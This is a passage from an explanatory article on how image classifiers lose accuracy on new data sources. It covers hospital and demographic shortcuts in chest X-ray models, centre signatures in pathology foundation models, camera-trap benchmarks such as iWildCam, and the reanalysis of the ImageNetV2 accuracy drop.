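Tests at outside hospitals may miss some shortcuts because, as with source B in the cow example, they cannot expose a cue that still predicts the label there. The difference in patients' positions went the same way in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its advantage. Networks could also recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. Zech and colleagues point to a similar cue from medical practice. Doctors treat a collapsed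 lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube, do well at many hospitals and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in the other three, which were curated by medical professionals. It tested only those two cues, so the three collections could still contain others, such as markers or positioning.

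### Age, sex and race as cues

A model can also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. Nobody had trained the networks to recognise these attributes, but a simple classifier could predict all three from the networks' features.

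Yang and colleagues measured whether the networks made more errors for some groups than for others. For the three diseases, they compared false-negative rates, the share of patients with the disease whom the network misses. With ordinary training, the rate for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Networks whose features encoded age more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.81.

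Yang and colleagues note that a network can encode age without using it. They tested the connection more directly with training methods that discourage reliance on such cues. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, while the first network learns features that make this prediction fail. Another concentrates training on the group with the highest error. At the home hospital, these methods closed the gap between groups in detecting an enlarged heart while keeping a similar AUC.

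The improvements often did not carry over to five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC on the original data also had a higher AUC on the new collections, but a smaller gap between patient groups on the original data did not reliably predict a smaller gap on the new collections. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the two gaps was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new collections. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

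Data from a new source can raise a network's error rate more for one group than for another, even if the rates were similar at first. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a network using only data from the hospital where it was trained. Choosing one whose features revealed little about the patient's demographic group led to more equal error rates at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups. This supports the idea that demographic cues contribute to unequal error rates, but there can be other causes, such as differences between groups in how common or severe a disease is. Age or sex can also be a real risk factor, and for some diagnoses a doctor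 would want the network to take it into account.

### Tissue slides and the signature of a laboratory

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope or as digital scans. Laboratories stain the slices to make cells visible, and the colours vary with the dyes, the staining procedure and the scanner.

Camelyon17 tests whether a classifier can cope with these differences. Its slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five hospitals are cut into small patches, and the classifier decides whether each patch contains tumour tissue. In the version in the WILDS benchmark suite, networks are trained on data from three of the hospitals, and the final test uses data from another. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the test hospital, a drop of 22.9 points.

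Since then, many researchers have moved from training a separate network for each task to using foundation models, large networks that learn from many unlabelled images. A foundation model turns any new image into a list of numbers, its features, from which a much simpler classifier can predict a diagnosis. The variety of their training images may not make these models less sensitive to the laboratory. As Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, the training method rewards the models for capturing any difference between images, including technical ones.

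*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) is an early comparison of ten such models on 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. Each cancer came from at least three centres, so the centre alone did not reveal the diagnosis. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83.0%. Even with features from the model that encoded the centre least, accuracy was higher for the centre (69.2%) than for the type of cancer (48.6%).

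De Jong and colleagues also introduced a robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre. The index is the ratio of the two totals over all patches:

R = neighbours with the same cancer / neighbours from the same centre

If, on average, 20 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer and 25 share the centre, the index is 20/25, or 0.8. Values below 1 mean the centre shapes the features more than the cancer does. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1. Up to nine neighbours can come from the same slide. These always share both the cancer and the centre, which pulls the index towards 1 and may hide some differences between models.

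To test whether the centre also causes mistakes, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. For every wrong answer, they checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong label came from. They included only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides, so about 20% of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre if the centre had no effect. For Phikon-v2, the closest neighbour with the wrong label came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, so the classifier had often matched patches by laboratory instead of disease.

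Kömen and colleagues extended this work into PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, with Camelyon among its sources. All 20 foundation models they tested encoded the centre to some degree. PathoROB uses a version of the index on which 1 means full robustness, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the preprint's scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). The ranking of models does not seem to depend much on the choice of slides, since *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 models and obtained similar rankings on three benchmarks.

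In Kömen and colleagues' experiments, models with a low index generalised less well and made serious errors in classifying tissue and searching for similar cases. Adjusting the colours of the images or removing differences between centres from the features reduced but did not eliminate these errors. The errors were on research images and do not show how often patients would be misdiagnosed in a clinic where pathologists check the results.

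The features that foundation models extract from chest X-rays also encode where the images came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used these features to identify the X-ray machine's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution, out of 37, with 46.6%. Random guessing would give about 7% and 3%, although always naming the most common manufacturer or institution could do better. Unlike the neighbour analysis of tissue slides, these results do not link the source to diagnostic errors.

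### Different patients, sicker patients and different labels

A model may score lower at a new hospital for several reasons. In the original comparison by Zech and colleagues, most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. The disease may therefore have been more advanced at one hospital than at another, which could have made it easier or harder to see.

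Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser rule than those at NIH or Indiana, because the program that extracted them from written reports counted pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A network trained on those labels partly learned a different definition of pneumonia, so concept shift could explain the drop from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH without any shortcut.

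The experiment with varied pneumonia rates is much stronger evidence, because the researchers named a cue, showed that a network could detect it and then changed how well the cue predicted the label. Differences in patients or labelling rules would not by themselves make the score rise regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia, though they could still explain part of the lower scores in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases come from one hospital, the network also learns the disease mainly from that hospital's patients and labels.

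DeGrave and colleagues tested whether differences in labelling explained the drop in performance. Authors tend to publish X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish collection labelled patients by laboratory tests, so some of its positive images may have shown no sign of the disease. The drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and simpler networks did not reduce it either. Labelling and network size are therefore unlikely to be the main causes, but the collections also differed in their patients and in the severity of the disease.

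Researchers can rule out differences between patients by staining or scanning the same tissue in different ways. Kömen and colleagues cite an experiment by Filiot and colleagues in which the features of the same slides varied substantially with the stain and the scanner. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training aimed at these two differences raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.05 to 0.37, with only small changes in how well the features separated biological classes. Staining and scanning therefore probably cause at least part of the 22.9-point gap on Camelyon17. The two accuracies alone are not enough to determine how much, because the new hospital's tumours may also have been harder to recognise.

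## Wildlife cameras at new locations, and the WILDS benchmark

Ecologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or movement. A study with hundreds of cameras can produce far more pictures than people can sort by hand, so ecologists want classifiers that identify the species. They usually train a classifier on pictures from existing cameras and then use it on pictures from new ones.

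A network can easily learn to recognise a fixed camera because the same rocks and bushes appear in every picture, much as other networks recognised the hospital from an X-ray. Each place also has its own mix of species, so the network can often be right by predicting the camera's most common animal, like the rule that answered "car" for every image from one photo collection. This shortcut fails at a new camera, where the background is unfamiliar.

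Each camera in the iWildCam collection recorded only a small share of the collection's 182 classes. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) counted the classes at each of the 323 cameras and found that half had fewer than five and none had more than 24.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose at new cameras. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 randomly chosen cameras in the American Southwest. Each picture showed one of 15 kinds of animal or was empty. Because all the cameras were in one region, the plants and animals were similar across locations.

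Ten cameras supplied the training images, taken on even-numbered days. Images from the same cameras on odd-numbered days formed the test set for seen locations. Nine other cameras supplied the test set for new locations, and the researchers used a further camera to decide when to stop training. They alternated days because a split at a single date would have added seasonal changes to the comparison.

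They trained one network on whole pictures and another on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, leaving out empty pictures in both cases. The cameras often take several pictures in a burst, so the researchers also scored each burst as a whole, using the network's most confident answer within it.

| Input | Error at seen cameras | Error at new cameras | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
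| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points | 115% |
| Whole pictures, burst | 17.7% | 34.5% | 16.8 points | 95% |
| Cropped picture | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points | 140% |
| Cropped pictures, burst | 7.1% | 15.8% | 8.7 points | 123% |

Adding more pictures from the same ten cameras improved accuracy at new cameras only slightly. Accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a species needs about 20 times as many training pictures to reach the same error rate at new cameras as at seen ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from fitted lines that match the data for individual species poorly.

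Locating animals transferred better to new cameras than naming them did. Beery and colleagues trained detectors to draw a box around each animal, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. One detector's mean average precision was 77.1 at seen cameras and 70.2 at new ones. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers scored whole bursts, with 84.8 at seen cameras and 84.1 at new ones.

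### How much of the loss comes from the background

Cropping reduced the gap from 22.0 to 11.4 points. It removes most of the background, but it also enlarges the animal. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant animal keeps much more detail after cropping. Some of the 10.6-point reduction may therefore come from the extra detail rather than from removing the background.

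Shortcuts could also account for some of the remaining 11.4 points. A box around an animal still contains some ground and leaves, as well as the effects of the camera's lighting, which was infrared at some locations and a white flash at others. Cropping also didn't help in relative terms, since the error still more than doubled at new cameras.

Beery and colleagues thought a change in species frequencies was unlikely to explain the loss, because the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. This similarity is evidence against label shift as the main cause, but it does not rule out the camera shortcut, which depends on the mix of species at each training camera. They did not measure the effect of lighting separately. Some of the errors they describe can be explained without a shortcut, such as confusing a bobcat with a cat, or with a raccoon when the bobcat was in an unusual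 pose.

Later papers describe the result more confidently. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) attributes the loss largely to networks relying on the repeated background, and *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a network learns the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of its training cameras instead of the animals. But the network trained on crops was still correct about 80% of the time at new cameras, which would be hard without learning something about the animals. Beery and colleagues did not run the more direct test of placing the same animal on backgrounds from different cameras.

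### iWildCam and macro F1

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice, including iWildCam and Camelyon17. They chose datasets on which models trained in the ordinary way performed much worse under the shift. They left out others where the drop was small, such as one for recognising objects on roads in different places. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate how often a new source causes a large drop in performance.

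iWildCam has 203,029 pictures from cameras in several countries. About a third are empty, and "empty" is one of the 182 classes. Koh and colleagues randomly divided the cameras into groups for training, validation and testing. Developers use the validation images to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so the final test images play no part in those choices. The table gives the results of ordinary training with a standard image network.

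| Part | Cameras | Pictures | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 | | |
| Validation, seen cameras | From the training group | 7,314 | 82.5% | 48.8 |
| Validation, new cameras | 32 others | 14,961 | 62.7% | 37.4 |
| Test, seen cameras | From the training group | 8,154 | 75.7% | 47.0 |
| Test, new cameras | 48 others | 42,791 | 71.6% | 31.0 |

The main score is macro F1. For each species, precision P is the share of pictures given that label that really show the species, and recall R is the share of the species' pictures that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two:

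F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 40%, for example, when precision is 60% and recall is 30%. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes in the test set, so a species with ten pictures counts as much as one with ten thousand. Koh and colleagues chose it because rare and endangered species are often the most important to monitor. On a test set with all 182 classes and 34% empty pictures, a classifier that labeled every picture "empty" would have an accuracy of 34% but a macro F1 of 0.3 out of 100.

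On the test cameras, macro F1 fell by 16.0 points and accuracy by 4.1. Common classes dominate accuracy, so the network's performance probably fell most on rarer species. The two test sets also do not contain exactly the same species, which could affect macro F1. Species absent from the training set cannot explain the drop, because Koh and colleagues removed test pictures of them. Such species can matter in real use, and *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes losses in new regions to both new backgrounds and unseen species.

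The gap also depends heavily on which cameras the model is tested on. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on the validation cameras, almost five times the drop on the test cameras, while macro F1 fell by 11.4 points. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the differences in accuracy to the share of empty pictures, which varies between cameras.

### Choosing the in-distribution score

The scores of 47.0 and 31.0 come from different pictures, so part of the gap may be due to the 48 new cameras taking pictures that are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that the ID and OOD scores should ideally come from the same test images, as in the comparisons within a column for the older photo collections. They describe five ways to obtain an ID score.

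| Comparison | Training images | Images for the ID score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Original source | Original source | The new source may be harder |
| Test-to-test | New source | New source | Needs a large labelled training set from the new source |
| Mixed-to-test | Both sources | New source | Fitting both sources may lower the ID score |
| Random split | All sources, shuffled | All sources, shuffled | The test images still differ from the OOD ones |
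| Average | Original source | All groups, averaged, against the worst group | The worst group may be harder |

No WILDS dataset uses the test-to-test comparison, because none has enough labelled images from the new source. The mixed-to-test comparison, which adds some images from the new source to the training set, is more practical. On Camelyon17, moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the accuracy lost at the new hospital did not come from harder images.

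The benchmark's two satellite datasets also use this comparison. In FMoW, a network classifies images into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and is scored on images from 2016 onwards, by its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. In PovertyMap, a network estimates household wealth in countries missing from the training data. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.45 with survey results, compared with 0.60 when the training data include those countries.

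On FMoW, the size of the gap depends on the comparison used. Irie and colleagues list the original network's scores as 58.3% on new images from the training period and 32.3% on later ones, a gap of 26.0 points. In the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues got 48.6% on later images, which reduces the gap to 16.3 points. More than a third of the apparent loss may therefore come from harder test images, although training on a mixture may also have lowered the ID score.

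For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues report only the train-to-train comparison. They expected the groups of cameras to be about equally difficult because they had assigned the cameras at random, but they also noted large differences between cameras and recommended a mixed-to-test comparison for future work. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) provides weak evidence that the new cameras are not harder. It reports that CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, had a macro F1 of 8.7 at the seen cameras and 11.0 at the new ones before any training on iWildCam. The evidence is weak because scores this low are a poor guide to how hard the pictures would be for a better classifier.

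Even a comparison on the same test images would not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because a network trained on pictures from the new cameras could also learn shortcuts from them, as with Caltech-101. Koh and colleagues suggest that differences in lighting, camera angle, background, vegetation, colour and species mix encourage networks to associate certain species with certain places. They did not measure how much each difference contributes to the 16-point loss.

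### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on iWildCam have improved, mainly with networks first trained on much larger image collections. An update to the benchmark added unlabelled images. According to the WILDS website, it did not change the labelled data or the metrics, so newer scores are comparable with the original ones if researchers use the official split.

| Network and training | Macro F1, seen cameras | Macro F1, new cameras |
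|---|---|---|
| Original network, ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Smaller CLIP, ordinary further training | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Smaller CLIP, with limits on new features | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| Larger CLIP, adapted to each new camera | Not reported | 48.6 |

With ordinary further training, the smaller CLIP matched the original network at cameras seen in training and scored 4.6 points higher at new ones. The third row shows results for the method proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, which discourages the network from using features that were inactive before the further training. This method raised both scores and left a gap of 11.5 points between them.

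*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) has the highest score at new cameras in the table, 48.6. Its method uses 16 unlabelled pictures from each new camera to adjust the classifier to that location. The score is higher than the original network's score at seen cameras, but the gap between seen and new cameras may remain, because the larger network might also do much better at seen cameras.

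Small differences between methods on iWildCam are hard to interpret. Irie and colleagues saved versions of a network during training, then chose one by its accuracy on the validation cameras and another by its macro F1 on the same cameras. The first was 2.5 points more accurate than the second on the validation cameras but 0.4 points less accurate on the test cameras. The validation cameras are unreliable for choosing a model because they differ from both the training and the test cameras. Checking the network more often during training was enough to raise macro F1 on the validation cameras from 36.2 to 38.3.

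Papers also describe the data inconsistently. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) gives 323 training cameras and 91 test cameras, but the official split has 243 and 48. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives a total of 323,847 pictures, about 120,000 more than the official count. Scores from different papers may therefore not come from the same test. The labels also contain errors, because some ecologists label every picture in a burst with the same animal, even those taken after it has left. Koh and colleagues say these errors affect seen and new cameras equally, so they limit the scores at both.

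### Large wildlife models and changes over time

Many current systems use a general detector to find the animal and then classify the cropped picture. *Standing on Open Shoulders* cites a large comparison in which this raised macro F1 by around 25% over classifying whole pictures. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tests such a system for a single region. Its classifier had a macro F1 of 99.1 on new crops from the training collections, and the whole system scored 90.2 on pictures from other collections. The second score also counts animals that the detector missed, so the difference is not due only to the new source. Accuracy was between 89% and 91% in desert, savanna and woodland, which the paper takes as a sign that the model does not rely on the background of any one habitat. This comparison would not reveal reliance on the backgrounds of individual training cameras,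 which could lower accuracy in all three habitats.

Average scores can hide large differences between cameras. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text that can name over 800,000 species. They gave it a list of the species expected at each of 546 cameras but did not train it further. Accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. These results do not show why accuracy varied, since some cameras may have species that are easier to tell apart.

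Jeon and colleagues also found that pictures from the same camera can change over time, as seasons change the vegetation and animals come and go. At 20 cameras, they repeatedly trained BioCLIP 2 on all the earlier pictures from a camera and tested it on pictures from the next period, usually about a month. This training lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to changes in backgrounds and species, and to having very few training pictures of some animals. A training method designed for scarce and unbalanced data raised the average to 82.2%.

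In the older benchmarks, Beery et al. and Koh et al. mixed training and test days over the same period, so a test picture could come from the day after a training picture. Their ID scores, measured at cameras seen in training, are therefore probably higher than an ecologist would get at the same cameras in later months.

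## ImageNet's test set collected a second time

ImageNet, the large collection of web images that Torralba and Efros included in their tests, was first released in 2009. Its most widely used version has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, and researchers usually compare models by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the image source the same, whereas the hospital and wildlife benchmarks deliberately change it. They collected 10,000 new images by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's validation set, then ran existing models on them. If they had reproduced the source exactly, and years of developing models against the old images had not inflated the scores, each model should have scored about the same on both sets.

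### Repeating the collection

The candidate photographs came from Flickr, as in the original, and from about the same years, because objects such as mobile phones have changed since then. Many photographs that a search returns do not show the object searched for, so ImageNet's makers had hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that did.

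Recht and colleagues copied this task closely. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images, a definition of one class and a link to a Wikipedia article, and selected the images that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also included some of the original validation images, to measure how often the same workers accepted them. The researchers then chose ten new images per class, checked them by hand and removed any they found to be mislabelled. They called the resulting test set ImageNetV2.

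Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The table gives the scores of six models. Fisher vectors are a method from before neural networks became dominant.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
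| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2%

The line predicts that a model with 60% accuracy on the original images will have 46.4% on the new ones, a drop of 13.6 points, and that a model with 80% will have 68.6%, a drop of 11.4 points. Later research has used such lines to measure robustness.

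### Three possible causes

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the distributions from which the two sets were drawn. A stands for a model's accuracy, so A(D) is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of images from the original source. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

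The last bracket is the generalisation gap. No developer had used the new images, so they are a fair sample of D′, and the gap here comes only from random sampling. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most about one percentage point either way, which is far too small to explain the drop.

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had compared models on the same validation images for almost ten years and kept the designs that scored best. Some may have suited these particular images by chance, in which case their scores overstate A(D).

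The middle bracket is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two collections. A single model's scores are not enough to separate this gap from the adaptivity gap, because A(D) is unknown.

Across the models tested, each point of accuracy gained on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If much of the progress had been overfitting to the original images, it would have largely disappeared on the new ones, and the gap would have been wider for newer models, which came out of more rounds of tuning on the original set. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the collection of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. Accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points, and each point gained on the old set came with about 1.7 on the new one.

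This is good evidence against overfitting that grows with each generation of models, but it does not rule out a constant amount that lowers every model's new score equally. Recht and colleagues point out that testing for this would probably require a second sample from the original collection effort, and they knew of none.

### How the choice of images changes accuracy

An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it as an example of its class, and it measures how clear the image is. If eight out of ten workers select a photograph as a "throne", its selection frequency is 0.8.

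Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same Flickr candidates. For the main one, they matched the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the original test set. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, they took four of the ten new goldfish images from that range. For the second, they sampled images with a frequency of at least 0.7. For the third, they took the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

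| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 0.71 | |
| New, matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| New, at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| New, ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed average accuracy by almost 14 points, although all three sets came from the same website and workers had accepted most of the labels. The best and worst neural networks in the study differed by about as much, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it.

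Harder images could also explain why the drops were so regular. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill s. The difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. Setting this fall at 0.34 to fit the scores gives new accuracies of 72.9% for PNASNet, 43.0% for AlexNet and 23.5% for Fisher vectors, all within about a point of the real ones. The formula also gives PNASNet a smaller drop than AlexNet, so a slope above 1 doesn't require the better models to have any special robustness. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and do not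 claim that it is the true explanation.

Models were 11.8 points less accurate on the matched set than on the original images, even though the matched set had a slightly higher average selection frequency and so, by this measure, should have been no harder.

### Why the matching failed

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of a very large number of workers who would accept it. By chance, an unclear image can score high or a clear one low. Images with the same score can therefore have different true frequencies on average, depending on the pool they came from. ImageNet's validation images had already passed one round of selection, while the Flickr candidates had not.

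Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear and unclear. Workers accept clear images 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time. ImageNet has 800 clear images and 200 unclear ones, while the Flickr pool has 200 clear and 800 unclear. Ten workers judge every image, and the researchers match images that exactly eight workers accepted. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of getting exactly eight acceptances, and an unclear one has a 12.1% chance.

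| | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 800 | 200 |
| Unclear images | 200 | 800 |
| Clear images with 8 of 10 votes | 155 | 39 |
| Unclear images with 8 of 10 votes | 24 | 97 |
| True selection frequency of the matched images | 86% | 69% |

All the matched images have a measured frequency of 80%, but most of the ImageNet images are clear and most of the Flickr images are not. If ten new workers judged them, the ImageNet images would average about 8.6 votes and the Flickr images about 6.9. Each group would move back towards the average of its own pool, an effect called regression to the mean. A classifier that is right on 80% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones would score 76% on the matched ImageNet images and 59% on the matched Flickr images, although its accuracy on each kind is the same in both sets. Rechecking the original votes would not reveal the problem,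 because the researchers used those votes to match the two sets.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes. They mixed old and new images in the same grids and had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the earlier votes, the new images had been 2 points ahead.

Both averages were well above those in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. To check that these changes had not produced the result, they reanalysed the votes from the first study. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes caused part of the drop.

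Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images were as clear as the original ones. They measured each model's accuracy on the new images at each level of selection frequency, then averaged these accuracies, weighting each level by how common it is among the original images. When they calculated selection frequencies directly from the 40 votes, the average drop shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because 40 votes give a noisy measure, they also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

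Models lost 11.7 points on ImageNetV2, and about 8 of those points were associated with images that people also accepted less often. The corrected figure of 3.6 points is the remainder, which could come from overfitting to the old images or from other differences between the sets. Part of it may be bias that the correction missed, since some workers accept more images than others regardless of what the images show. Two groups of workers, several years apart, had also accepted the original images, while only one group had accepted the new ones.

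The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting, because the slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01. With an uncertainty of 0.09, the slope may be slightly below 1. The corrected scores still provide no evidence that progress on the old images failed to carry over to new ones.

### How people score on both sets

If the new images were hard because they were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, careful people should do worse on them too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five of its authors. They practised on other ImageNet images, then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in random order, without knowing which set an image came from. They could consult a guide they had written and 100 training images for each class.

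The study also changed the scoring. A photograph labelled "desk" may show a screen and a keyboard, which are also ImageNet classes, but standard accuracy counts either answer as a mistake. Shankar and colleagues reviewed the answers of 72 models and all five people, and accepted any label that was correct for the image.

With this scoring, all the models still lost about 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, while each person's two scores were within 1 point of each other. One person scored 95.7% on the original images and 94.8% on the new ones. A network first trained on a billion Instagram pictures started at almost the same level, 95.5%, but fell to 89.6%, so starting close to a perfect score doesn't fully explain why the people's scores changed so little.

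Three of the five had seen the test images months earlier, while reviewing the models' answers. The other two had not, and their scores fell by only 0.9 and 0.7 points. Trained people can therefore identify the new images about as well as the old ones, so the new images are harder mainly for the models. This is compatible with the lower selection frequencies, because the Mechanical Turk workers judged whole grids without this training, and an image that is unclear at a glance can still be identifiable with some care.

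### Reassessments since 2024

More recent studies have questioned whether the drop reflects a weakness in the models. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the drop to images with several correct labels. By their count, 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 have more than one, compared with 16% of the original images. Under standard scoring, 315 models lost between 6 and 14 points. When any correct label counted, they lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than 1.

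This conflicts with the 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues found under a similar rule. The labels are a likely reason, because Anzaku and colleagues took the extra labels for the two sets from two separate projects. If the ImageNetV2 project accepted extra labels more readily, that would both raise its count of multi-label images and make it easier for models to score well. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues, who reviewed both sets in the same way, that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images have multiple labels. If that estimate is more accurate, multiple labels explain much less of the drop. Some gap also remained when Anzaku and colleagues compared images with the same number of labels, so their conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 goes beyond their results.

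*Re-assessing accuracy degradation* (Anzaku, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two test sets using the models' confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. The 286 ImageNet models studied tended to be less confident on ImageNetV2. When the researchers paired images from the two sets on which a model was equally confident, the difference in accuracy became much smaller. This suggests that confidence remains informative on the new images, which is useful for anyone who relies on it. But the pairing leaves out many of the new images on which the model is unsure, and much of the accuracy loss occurs on those images. A model could therefore be equally accurate on the paired images from both sets and still make many more mistakes on ImageNetV2 as a whole.

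Wrong labels account for some of the errors on the hardest images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 36 models on ImageNetV2. The models classified 72% of all its images correctly, but only 23% of those that a screen had flagged as hard. On the hard images whose labels passed a further check, they were right 45% of the time, so correctly labelled images can still be very hard for models. These figures do not show whether wrong labels are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set.

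*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports the same loss of 11 to 14 points for networks that learned their features from unlabeled images. A few of these networks changed places in the ranking, so a small lead on the original images may not carry over to new ones.

### A gap without a known shortcut

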